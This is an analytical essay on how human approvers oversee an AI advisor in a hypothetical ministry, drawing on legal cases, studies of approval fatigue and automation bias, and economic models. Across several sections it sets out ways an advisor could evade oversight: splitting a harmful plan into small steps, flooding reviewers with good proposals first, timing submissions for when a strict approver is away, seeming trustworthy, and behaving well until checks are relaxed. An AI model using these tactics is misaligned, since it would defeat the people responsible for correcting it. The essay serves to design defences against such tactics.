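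Rules that apply to a combined total fail when nobody is able to add up the parts. The US Supreme Court described an example in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the whole debt without reporting it. At the local banks he learned that they also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank.

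Each bank handled one ordinary purchase below the limit. Adding up a customer's transactions within one bank could not reveal the pattern, which existed only across banks. Prosecutors later pieced it together, and a jury convicted Ratzlaf under a separate law against splitting transactions to avoid a report. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four because the government had not proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge the same year.

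The legal argument was about what Ratzlaf knew, and a test of knowledge would suit the ministry poorly. Its officials would have approved a series of recommendations in good faith, without splitting anything on purpose, and only the advisor would have known how the pieces fitted together. A rule against splitting should therefore apply whenever the pieces add up to something large, whatever anyone intended. The EU's ban on dividing contracts comes closer to this because it depends on the effect of the division.

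A rule that applies to a total can also fail because the total leaves something out. On 26 October 2008 Porsche announced that it held 42.6% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, along with options tied to another 31.5%. The options paid out in cash, and German law at the time did not require investors to disclose options of that kind. Because the state of Lower Saxony owned about another fifth, far fewer shares were available to buy than other investors had believed. The price soared as those who had bet against Volkswagen rushed to buy shares. Germany later extended its disclosure rules to such options.

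The ministry could make a similar mistake by counting only money. The supplier might offer its log-in system for free, and the spare copy of the tax records might cost very little. A more useful total would be the share of the state's records that the supplier can read, or could withhold in a dispute. The total should also include records held by other companies whose platforms run on the advisor's AI system. If two such companies each received half the records, that system would have access to all the records.

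Someone must then decide which steps are related and keep the count up to date, using a reliable record of past approvals. An AI advisor would do this dull work quickly and well, so the ministry will be tempted to give it the job. The advisor would then decide which of its own recommendations are related.

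## Do approvers keep checking when nearly everything is sound?

In the ministry example so far, each approver has let through 30% of harmful proposals, whether the file was her first of the day or her fiftieth. But real people tend to pay less attention when faults are rare, when there is too much to read, and when somebody else is checking the same thing. An advisor that gives plenty of good advice makes faults rarer and adds to the reading, even if it means no harm.

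### When faults are rare

Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is harmful, and that the ministry's lawyer notices something odd in 70% of harmful proposals and 10% of sound ones. In 10,000 proposals, she will notice something odd in 70 harmful ones and 990 sound ones, so about fourteen of every fifteen investigations will turn up nothing. If only one proposal in a thousand is harmful, about 143 of every 144 will turn up nothing. She may reasonably start to ignore small oddities, and then she will miss harmful proposals she would once have caught.

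A chain of approvers makes this worse for whoever comes last. Suppose one in a hundred proposals reaching the analyst is harmful, and each approver independently passes 90% of sound proposals and 30% of harmful ones. The lawyer, who is second, then sees one harmful proposal in about 300, and the minister, who is fifth, sees one in about 8,000. A minister who receives 50 proposals a year would see a harmful one about once every 160 years, so she would have little chance to learn what one looks like.

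Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a programming study the company ran with 1,053 paid testers, in which an AI system asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the study replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

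The testers weren't risking their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated check that replaces these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Even so, few testers caught the command at any stage.

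An advisor that wanted a harmful proposal approved could send fifty good ones first, so that the approver stops checking closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a system able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations and timing to avoid inspection. They also worry about developers training AI systems on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so this training would produce more of both and make proposals easier to approve without reading, even if nobody intended it.

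### When there is too much to read

Suppose the lawyer can spend 20 hours a month reviewing the advisor's proposals. That allows two hours each for ten proposals, but an AI system can easily write 400, which would get three minutes each.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

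| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and handled the extra load with quick approvals, though a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without comment.

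Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written work. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those the company labelled AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. So the extra volume seems to have reduced review of all changes. Some of the reduction was deliberate, because the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

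The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. Perhaps the missing reviews had caught few serious errors, or the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss incidents and hidden defects. The measures would also miss a harmful change that someone had designed to go unnoticed, because developers undo a change only once they notice a problem.

Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by people together with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which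 suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for it.

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna worked much faster than any of these reviewers, according to a 2023 investigation by the newsroom ProPublica. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took the figure from internal spreadsheets.

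According to ProPublica, a computer program picked out the claims and Cigna's doctors signed off on them in batches. If so, the doctors kept the formal authority to refuse a claim, but the program had most of the real authority. A Cigna spokesperson, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, called the account a "mischaracterization" of a process that speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings.

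Managers can also set the pace directly. A later ProPublica report, republished by the campaign group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Some of the company's doctors complained that they could not do the job well that quickly. An attentive approver working at that pace may still not have time to read the file.

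### When somebody else is checking too

Psychologists call the kind of shirking that Sagan feared among extra guards *social loafing*. How much people loaf seems to depend on their partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who inspect images in pairs, summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to loaf when their partner performed well. Researchers did not find loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and people with a poor partner sometimes worked harder.

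The study also gives a reason to expect the second inspector to loaf more than the first, who knows that someone will see her work. The second can see that the work has already been done well. *Lean back or lean in?*, which examines teams of people and robots, adds that loafing becomes likely when nobody can trace the result to one member of the team. The minister signs last, after four capable colleagues, and will share any blame with them, so on this evidence she is the approver most likely to loaf.

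Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of about 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught 70% of what the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9.

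The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. It amounts to about one error avoided per 1,160 medicines. If a second check takes two minutes, avoiding one error takes nearly 39 hours of nursing time. That could easily be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but much less so for a mild painkiller.

A systematic review, described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies that compared single and double checks had not established whether the second nurse checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent second checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer and merely confirms it. Both kinds can leave the same two signatures on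 the chart. Nurses also skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, a belief that the risk is low, or the lack of a second nurse.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* tested hospital staff in a simulation with planted medication errors and hazards. They dealt correctly with a median of six out of eight problems, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and only 55% noticed the wrong drug strength or form. They carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a proper double-check.

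Simulations probably still overstate what a second check achieves on a ward. The participants met several problems in a single session. At the rates in the classic comparison, a nurse would have to go through more than 300 medicines to meet one error, while being interrupted and with other patients waiting. Simulations are better for measuring what a careful check can catch, but ward data are better for measuring how much routine checks help. An institution that tests its approvers only on a training day will probably overestimate how well they check during the rest of the year.

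### Three minutes for a warrant

US police often need a judge's warrant before they search a home or a phone. An officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement meant to show *probable cause*, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The judge is supposed to examine it independently, so one person proposes the search and another judges its merit before approving it.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined how long judges take to review warrant applications, using records of 33,465 reviews from Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The median time from opening an affidavit to deciding on it was 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first attempt and about 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

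The typical approved affidavit was about 980 words long, which an average adult would take about four minutes to read. Judges probably read faster, and they can skip standard wording. De Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for this and several other explanations. For example, excluding drink-driving cases, which are urgent and nearly identical, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.07, where 1 would be perfect), although length did make some difference once they controlled for other factors.

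Refusals took longer than approvals, with a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds, even though a judge can refuse as soon as one required element is missing but must find all of them to approve. This suggests that judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. If so, a carefully written proposal with nothing odd on its surface would get the least attention.

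De Figueiredo and colleagues do not think the judges were simply rubber-stamping. The judges refused some applications, and their approval rates ranged from nearly 100% for some to under 80% for others. Several police officers said they knew which judges to avoid and often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. The ministry's advisor could likewise wait until a strict approver goes on leave.

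The study could not show how many applications deserved approval. Officers may learn what judges require and so rarely submit a weak case. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this explains much of the high approval rate but believe hurried reading also contributes. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026) reports that members of the state's judiciary disagree with the conclusions.

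### What a signature is worth

A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If 98% of applications deserve approval, a perfect judge will approve 98% of them, and so will a judge who refuses one in fifty at random. What matters is how differently the approver treats good and bad proposals. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × (chance of approving a harmful proposal / chance of approving a sound one).

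An approver who passes 30% of harmful proposals and 90% of sound ones, a ratio of one-third, cuts the odds that a proposal is harmful by two-thirds when she signs it. A judge who refuses at random has a ratio of 1, so his signature leaves those odds unchanged.

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of how much approval by a person supervising an AI system reduces the risk of a dangerous command. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, while the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. These were different groups of people, but if nearly all ordinary requests are safe, dangerous commands are approved about 0.89 times as often as safe ones. An approval then lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%. Five independent approvers who each approved 86.4% of dangerous commands would together let through 48% of them,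 compared with 0.24% if each approved only 30%.

The most direct way to measure this is again to plant flawed proposals, this time in the lawyer's normal work and without warning her. But a precise result requires many of them. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The ministry would therefore need to plant errors for a long time, or pool results from several approvers, to detect a gradual decline.

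Review time is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work becomes more complex. The Utah affidavits come close to the second pattern. But a long review proves little, since a judge may open a file and then step away. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can weigh the medical grounds for a claim in 1.2 seconds.

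A manager can also ask approvers for their reasons. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. They also suggest tracking whether an approver asks for more information when the stakes rise. Reasons are useful only if they are the approver's own. If the budget officer's explanation contains only what was in the advisor's memo, it is no evidence that she checked anything. An explanation that mentions a call to the supplier, or a figure from last year's invoices, is much better evidence.

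People may change their behaviour once they know what their managers measure. If the ministry rewards long reviews, approvers will leave files open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff in other ways. Planted errors are harder to game than review time, provided approvers cannot tell which errors were planted.

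### Planted errors and fewer approvals

Planted errors can improve checking as well as measure it, because they make faults more common. Suppose one in every hundred real proposals is harmful, and the ministry adds five flawed proposals to each hundred. If the lawyer still notices something odd in 70% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, about three in ten of her investigations will find a fault, up from one in fifteen. She has more reason to keep investigating, and she gets regular practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an approver who misses a planted error should get a break, a different task or more training.

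Someone has to write realistic but flawed proposals and make sure that none takes effect if everyone signs it. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so no dangerous command could run. If the ministry asked its advisor to write the tests, the advisor would know which files were tests and could be honest in all the others until it had an important reason not to be.

Some evidence supports asking people to approve fewer but more important things. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run single commands. This suggests that users read plans and form an opinion of them. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan, because they may reject plans when they would simply prefer a different approach.

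*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that organisations using AI agents concentrate required human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It would then relax the requirements for systems that prove reliable. That would save approvers' attention, but an advisor that behaved well only until the requirements were relaxed would also qualify, and a good record encourages people to stop checking.

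*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, found that units which double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. The survey can't show that selective checking caused the errors. Units with many errors may have introduced it in response, or units that used it may have been more willing to report errors. Units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, which would be strange if fewer checks caused the errors. Still, an institution that drops routine checks should plant errors in the items it still checks, to find out whether people have become more careful.

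Loafing needs a different remedy. If each approver is responsible for a particular question, such as who could read the tax files, an inspector can later see who missed what. Hiding earlier signatures until each approver has decided also interrupts a persuasion cascade, and it would stop the minister from relaxing on seeing four approvals.

The simplest protection against volume is to limit how many proposals the advisor may submit. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan how much their staff can review as carefully as they plan how much work to produce, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. If the ministry allowed ten proposals a month, the lawyer would have her two hours for each, and the advisor could no longer hide a harmful proposal among hundreds of sound ones. But the ministry would lose most of the other 390, many of which might have been good.

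## What happens when the advisor knows more than the approvers?

Even two hours with each proposal may not be enough for the ministry's lawyer if the advisor understands the subject far better than she does. She can refuse any proposal, but she may have no good way of telling which ones to refuse. Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where managers have the right to overrule subordinates who know more than they do.

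### Why an approver might sign without checking

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them, and some would be so damaging that nobody wants to pick one at random. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

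Suppose that the boss is an approver and the subordinate is an advisor. If the approver is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the advisor is informed, it recommends its own favourite, and she signs because that project will probably be fairly good for her too. The advisor's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the advisor has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, even though the approver has all the formal authority. She makes her own choice in 20% of cases, and in the remaining 8% neither of them knows enough to act. Once she is uninformed, signing is her best option, so the advisor doesn't have to deceive her and she isn't being lazy.

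The model also explains why she is so often uninformed. Suppose that her best project is worth 100 to her, and that the advisor's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If the advisor is informed half the time, she can expect 40 without doing any work, so finding out for herself is worth another 60. If the advisor is informed 90% of the time, she can expect 72 without any work, and finding out is worth only 28. In general, her gain from learning is

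*B* × (1 − *αe*),

where *B* is the value of her best project and *α* is the share of that value she gets from the advisor's favourite. The table assumes that becoming informed with probability *E* costs her 70*E*² in effort, and that she chooses the *E* that leaves her best off.

| | Advisor informed 50% of the time | Advisor informed 90% of the time | Advisor always informed |
|---|---|---|---|
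| Approver informed | 43% | 20% | 14% |
| Advisor's choice prevails | 29% | 72% | 86% |
| Nothing happens | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Approver's expected gain, after effort | 53 | 75 | 81 |

The better advisor takes most of the decisions away from the approver but leaves her much better off, so she would be foolish to get rid of it just because she makes fewer decisions.

These figures apply when the two investigate at the same time. In a ministry, an approver usually starts work after the proposal arrives. Her effort then depends on how closely she thinks the advisor's interests match her own, and no longer on how often the advisor is informed, because she already has an informed proposal in front of her. If she expects the advisor's favourite to be worth 80 to her, she will be informed 14% of the time, and if she expects 95, less than 4%. An advisor that hides its aims can therefore reduce checking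 just by seeming trustworthy.

An advisor could also make checking easier by telling the approver where to look, but it may lose by doing so. Suppose the approver's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the advisor as the advisor's own favourite. An advisor that is informed only half the time gains if the approver learns more, because it often has nothing to recommend, but one that is informed 90% of the time does better if the approver stays uninformed.

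Adding approvers may not solve the problem. Aghion and Tirole consider several bosses who share a project's benefits equally, so each gains only a fraction of what her own checking is worth and hopes a colleague will do it instead. With the table's figures for the effort of checking and an advisor that is informed 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of five approvers is informed is 16%, compared with 20% for one approver working alone. Five approvers can do better than one if a quick check takes very little effort and a thorough one takes a great deal, because five quick checks may then find more than one person would. Approvers whose interests conflict also have more reason to investigate for themselves, though an advisor may be able to play them off against each other.

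In the model, the approver can acquire knowledge whenever she makes the effort. In practice, she may lose the ability to do so. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. Calculators and search engines had not caused a similar decline, perhaps because they left the reasoning to the student. The study looked at students rather than officials, but a budget officer who has never built a cost estimate will find it harder to see what is wrong with one.

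One remedy is to choose approvers who already know a lot. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This should work as long as there are senior engineers who learned to program without AI.

### The president's friend

Choi Soon-sil influenced South Korea's government for years without holding office. She was a friend of Park Geun-hye, who became president in 2013. They had known each other since the 1970s, when Choi's father, a religious leader, befriended Park after an assassin killed Park's mother.

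During Park's presidency, an aide sent Choi drafts of speeches and confidential government papers. Choi commented on them, changed some of the wording and recommended people for public posts. Park also asked large companies to give money to two foundations that Choi effectively controlled, and the companies gave 77.4 billion won (nearly $70 million).

Choi had no security clearance for the papers, and nobody had vetted her for a post. Parliament could not question her about her advice because it did not know she was giving it. She reportedly visited the presidential compound without the usual visitor checks. But officials and companies received their instructions from the president or her staff, so anyone who checked whether the instructions were authentic would have found that they were.

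Some officials did resist. In 2013 two civil servants at the culture ministry wrote a critical report about a dispute in equestrian sport, in which Choi's daughter competed. Park complained about them, and they lost their posts. In 2014 a newspaper published a leaked document from the president's own office that alleged meddling by Choi's former husband. Park condemned the leak, and prosecutors pursued the suspected leakers.

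Outsiders eventually ended Choi's influence. Journalists began to investigate the foundations' money in 2016, and that October the broadcaster JTBC reported that a tablet computer it linked to Choi held drafts of Park's speeches. Park apologised the next day. Huge protests followed, parliament impeached her in December, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017. The court found that Park had concealed Choi's role and so kept parliament and the press from checking it. Choi later received a long prison sentence for bribery and other crimes.

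The Choi case is good evidence that a person can have real authority without formal authority, and that officials further down may be unable to stop her. It is weaker evidence about superior knowledge, because Choi did not know more about government than the ministries did. But Park trusted her, and trust has a similar effect in Aghion and Tirole's model, because an approver who thinks an advisor shares the approver's interests sees little reason to check.

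Choi also depended on secrecy, and her influence collapsed once the public learned of it. An AI advisor that a ministry had openly installed would be less vulnerable to exposure, because many people might think it sensible for the minister to nearly always follow its recommendations.

### Are two people better than one?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had an automated aid that announced events they had to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

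The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong, and students followed it about four times out of six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

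A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

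The participants were students, and only one member of each pair could press the buttons. Both watched the same screen and used the same aid. A second person working from separate records might have caught more.

Groups can rely on a machine more than individuals do. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. Some people decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. The groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate.

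Chat records from the experiment suggest how this happened. Some groups took the program's prediction as their starting point, and others used it to settle disagreements. If the ministry's approvers settled disagreements this way, the advisor would have a casting vote that nobody had formally given it. Groups with more varied thinking styles relied on the program less, but this did not make them noticeably more accurate.

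A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six teams of four. A simulated chatbot offered them answers, 13 right and six wrong. Natali and colleagues concluded that the teams relied on the chatbot less than individuals did, and that talking to other people improved performance more than the chatbot did.

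Six teams are too few to settle the matter, but the difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show her teammates why the answer is right. Nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend, so a group that has no better way to resolve an argument may turn to the program.

### How often officials overrule the machine

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they have kept the program's result in about 95% of cases.

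In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They said they had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react, and believed the program was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

The programs may usually have been right, so these figures, like the Utah judges' high approval rate, do not prove careless checking. The Polish figure is more suspicious, because a short questionnaire seems unlikely to have put more than 99% of people in the right group. Nobody can tell whether officials overruled the right cases without knowing which results were wrong. That is particularly hard to know in Spain, because police protection may prevent the violence that the program predicted.

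Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance when the advice will be wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI chatbot, which was randomly set to give the right answer to some questions and a confident wrong answer to others.

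| | Correct answers | AI's answer followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 46% | |
| AI available and right | 71% | 93% |
| AI available and wrong | 32% | 80% |

People consulted the chatbot about half the time, and when they did, they followed wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. Knowing that someone followed an answer therefore lowers the odds that it was wrong by only about 14%. People with access to the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

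Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. In later experiments, wrong advice still made people less accurate when they worked under time pressure, or when they earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

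The participants were answering puzzles for a study and had no professional duty to get them right, so an experienced lawyer might be more careful. But she would also face harder questions, where her first impression would be less reliable.

Recent research suggests two further problems for approvers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A ministry needs officials who will admit when they cannot judge a proposal, so that it can find someone who can. In Spatola's experiments, described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

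### When following advice is the right choice

Shaw and Nave point out that surrender isn't necessarily irrational, because following a more accurate system can be the best policy. Suppose that 95% of the advisor's proposals are sound, and that the lawyer, judging alone, recognises 80% of sound proposals and 80% of harmful ones. Out of 100 proposals, she would object to four of the five harmful ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so most of her objections would be mistaken. If a harmful proposal does about as much damage as a sound one does good, she should ignore her doubts and sign.

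She should act on them only if a harmful proposal does at least 4.75 times as much damage as a sound one does good. If 99% of the recommendations were sound, that threshold would rise to about 25 times, and at 99.9% it would be about 250 times. Her judgment would be no worse, but acting on it would become harder to justify. A review of her past objections would show that nearly all of them had left the ministry worse off.

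Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show how an arrangement can improve decisions on average while protecting people less when the AI is wrong. They compared two ways of combining people with AI, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the first, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the second, a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

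Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, mainly because people tend to stick with their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they changed their minds only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time.

But when the AI was wrong, it helped that people stuck to their own answers. People who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. This is probably because people and the AI often find the same cases difficult. Across the cases where the AI was wrong, the arrangement with separate judgments was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

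A hospital that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible should choose the more accurate arrangement, but a ministry worried about one disastrous recommendation should care more about the cases where the advisor is wrong. The ministry could keep the separate first judgments and, when they disagree on a major decision, stop and investigate instead of asking a tiebreaker. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases in Berger and colleagues' data, so investigating every disagreement would be impractical for routine decisions.

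An approver is justified in following the advisor when it has a good record on similar questions and nothing to gain from misleading the approver. If the advisor has accurately forecast heating costs hundreds of times, the approver has good reason to trust its next forecast, but much less reason to trust its choice of a supplier for the state's records, especially when that supplier's platform runs on the same AI system as the advisor.

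### Is checking easier than inventing?

An approver might not need to know as much as the advisor, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to 8,051. But they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, no matter who suggested those numbers or why.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way. Finding a proof may take years, but if its author writes it in a suitable formal language, a fairly simple program can confirm that every step follows. Similarly, a clerk who compares an invoice with the original order and the delivery record can catch a false claim without being as clever as the person who made it. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed boss can use this kind of evidence, by refusing to sign until the subordinate proves that a project isn't damaging.

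Each of these checks confirms a narrow claim. Checking a proof does not establish whether the theorem was the one people needed, and a matching invoice does not show that the ministry should have bought the goods. The payment check also fails if the advisor can write the delivery record as well as the invoice.

People may also fail to make easy checks. In a well-known question of the kind Shaw and Nave used, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a few seconds of arithmetic rules that out, because the bat alone would then cost $1.10. Skitka's students needed only to look at a gauge. It is safer to make such checks compulsory, for example with a payment system that won't release money until the records match.

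Explanations often fail to make advice easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that they rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and that they are useful only when they let the person verify the answer. Spatola cites a similar conclusion from Stanford, that explanations reduce overreliance when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone. An advisor's 40-page justification could give the lawyer more to read without making the advice easier to check.

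Finding a hidden flaw can be harder than creating one, because a reviewer has to rule out every possible flaw, while the person hiding one needs only one that works. In a lecture published in 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a trick involving a compiler, the program that turns what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. He showed how to alter a compiler so that it would add a secret way in whenever it processed the program that checks passwords. It would also add the same trick to new versions of itself, so a reviewer could read every line of the written code for both programs and find nothing.

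Long-range policy is even harder to check. To judge whether moving the state's records will leave the country better off in 20 years, the approvers would have to predict the supplier's prices, how future governments will behave and what other technology will become available. That is nearly the same work as designing the policy. They would also have to think of alternatives the advisor left out. Waiting for results would not fully settle the question, because nobody would see how the country would have fared under a different policy.

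Parts of such a plan are still easy to check. The lawyer can read the termination clause, and the budget officer can verify the first year's savings. But if they and their colleagues sign because every part they could check is sound, the minister may think they have approved the 20-year forecast too. The file should therefore list the claims that nobody could check.

The ministry can also check whether it could still reverse the policy, which is easier than judging whether the policy is wise. Before signing, and every year afterwards, it could try to restore its records from its own copy and run its services for a week without the supplier. Even officials who could not follow the advisor's forecasts would recognize a failed test. The ministry's own staff should design the test, because an advisor could pick the records that were easiest to restore.

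## What do audit trails and delay add?

Approvers who cannot judge a proposal when it arrives may be able to judge it later, once its effects appear. An audit trail raises the chance that somebody will discover a harmful act, though it blocks nothing by itself. Discovery can lead to correction, such as cancelling a contract, or to punishment, and people who expect to be caught may not act at all. Delay can also give inspectors time to look before a plan is complete.

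### One discovery in twenty steps

An advisor can have many proposals refused and still succeed if one is approved. But when there are inspections, a single discovery may end the plan, so the advisor has to avoid notice at every step.

Suppose that a plan takes 20 steps, that inspectors examine one step in ten, and that an inspection finds the fault 30% of the time. The chance of discovery at any one step is then only 3%. If the inspections are independent, the chance of discovery somewhere in the plan is

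1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

These inspectors check only one step in ten and miss most faults, yet they stop nearly half of such plans. They would stop 95% of plans with 100 steps. An advisor that splits its plan into small pieces to get it past the approvers therefore gives the inspectors more chances to stop it, if each piece contains a fault. If keeping a spare copy of the tax records is sensible in itself, an inspector will find nothing wrong with it, and only a rule that adds the steps together will help.

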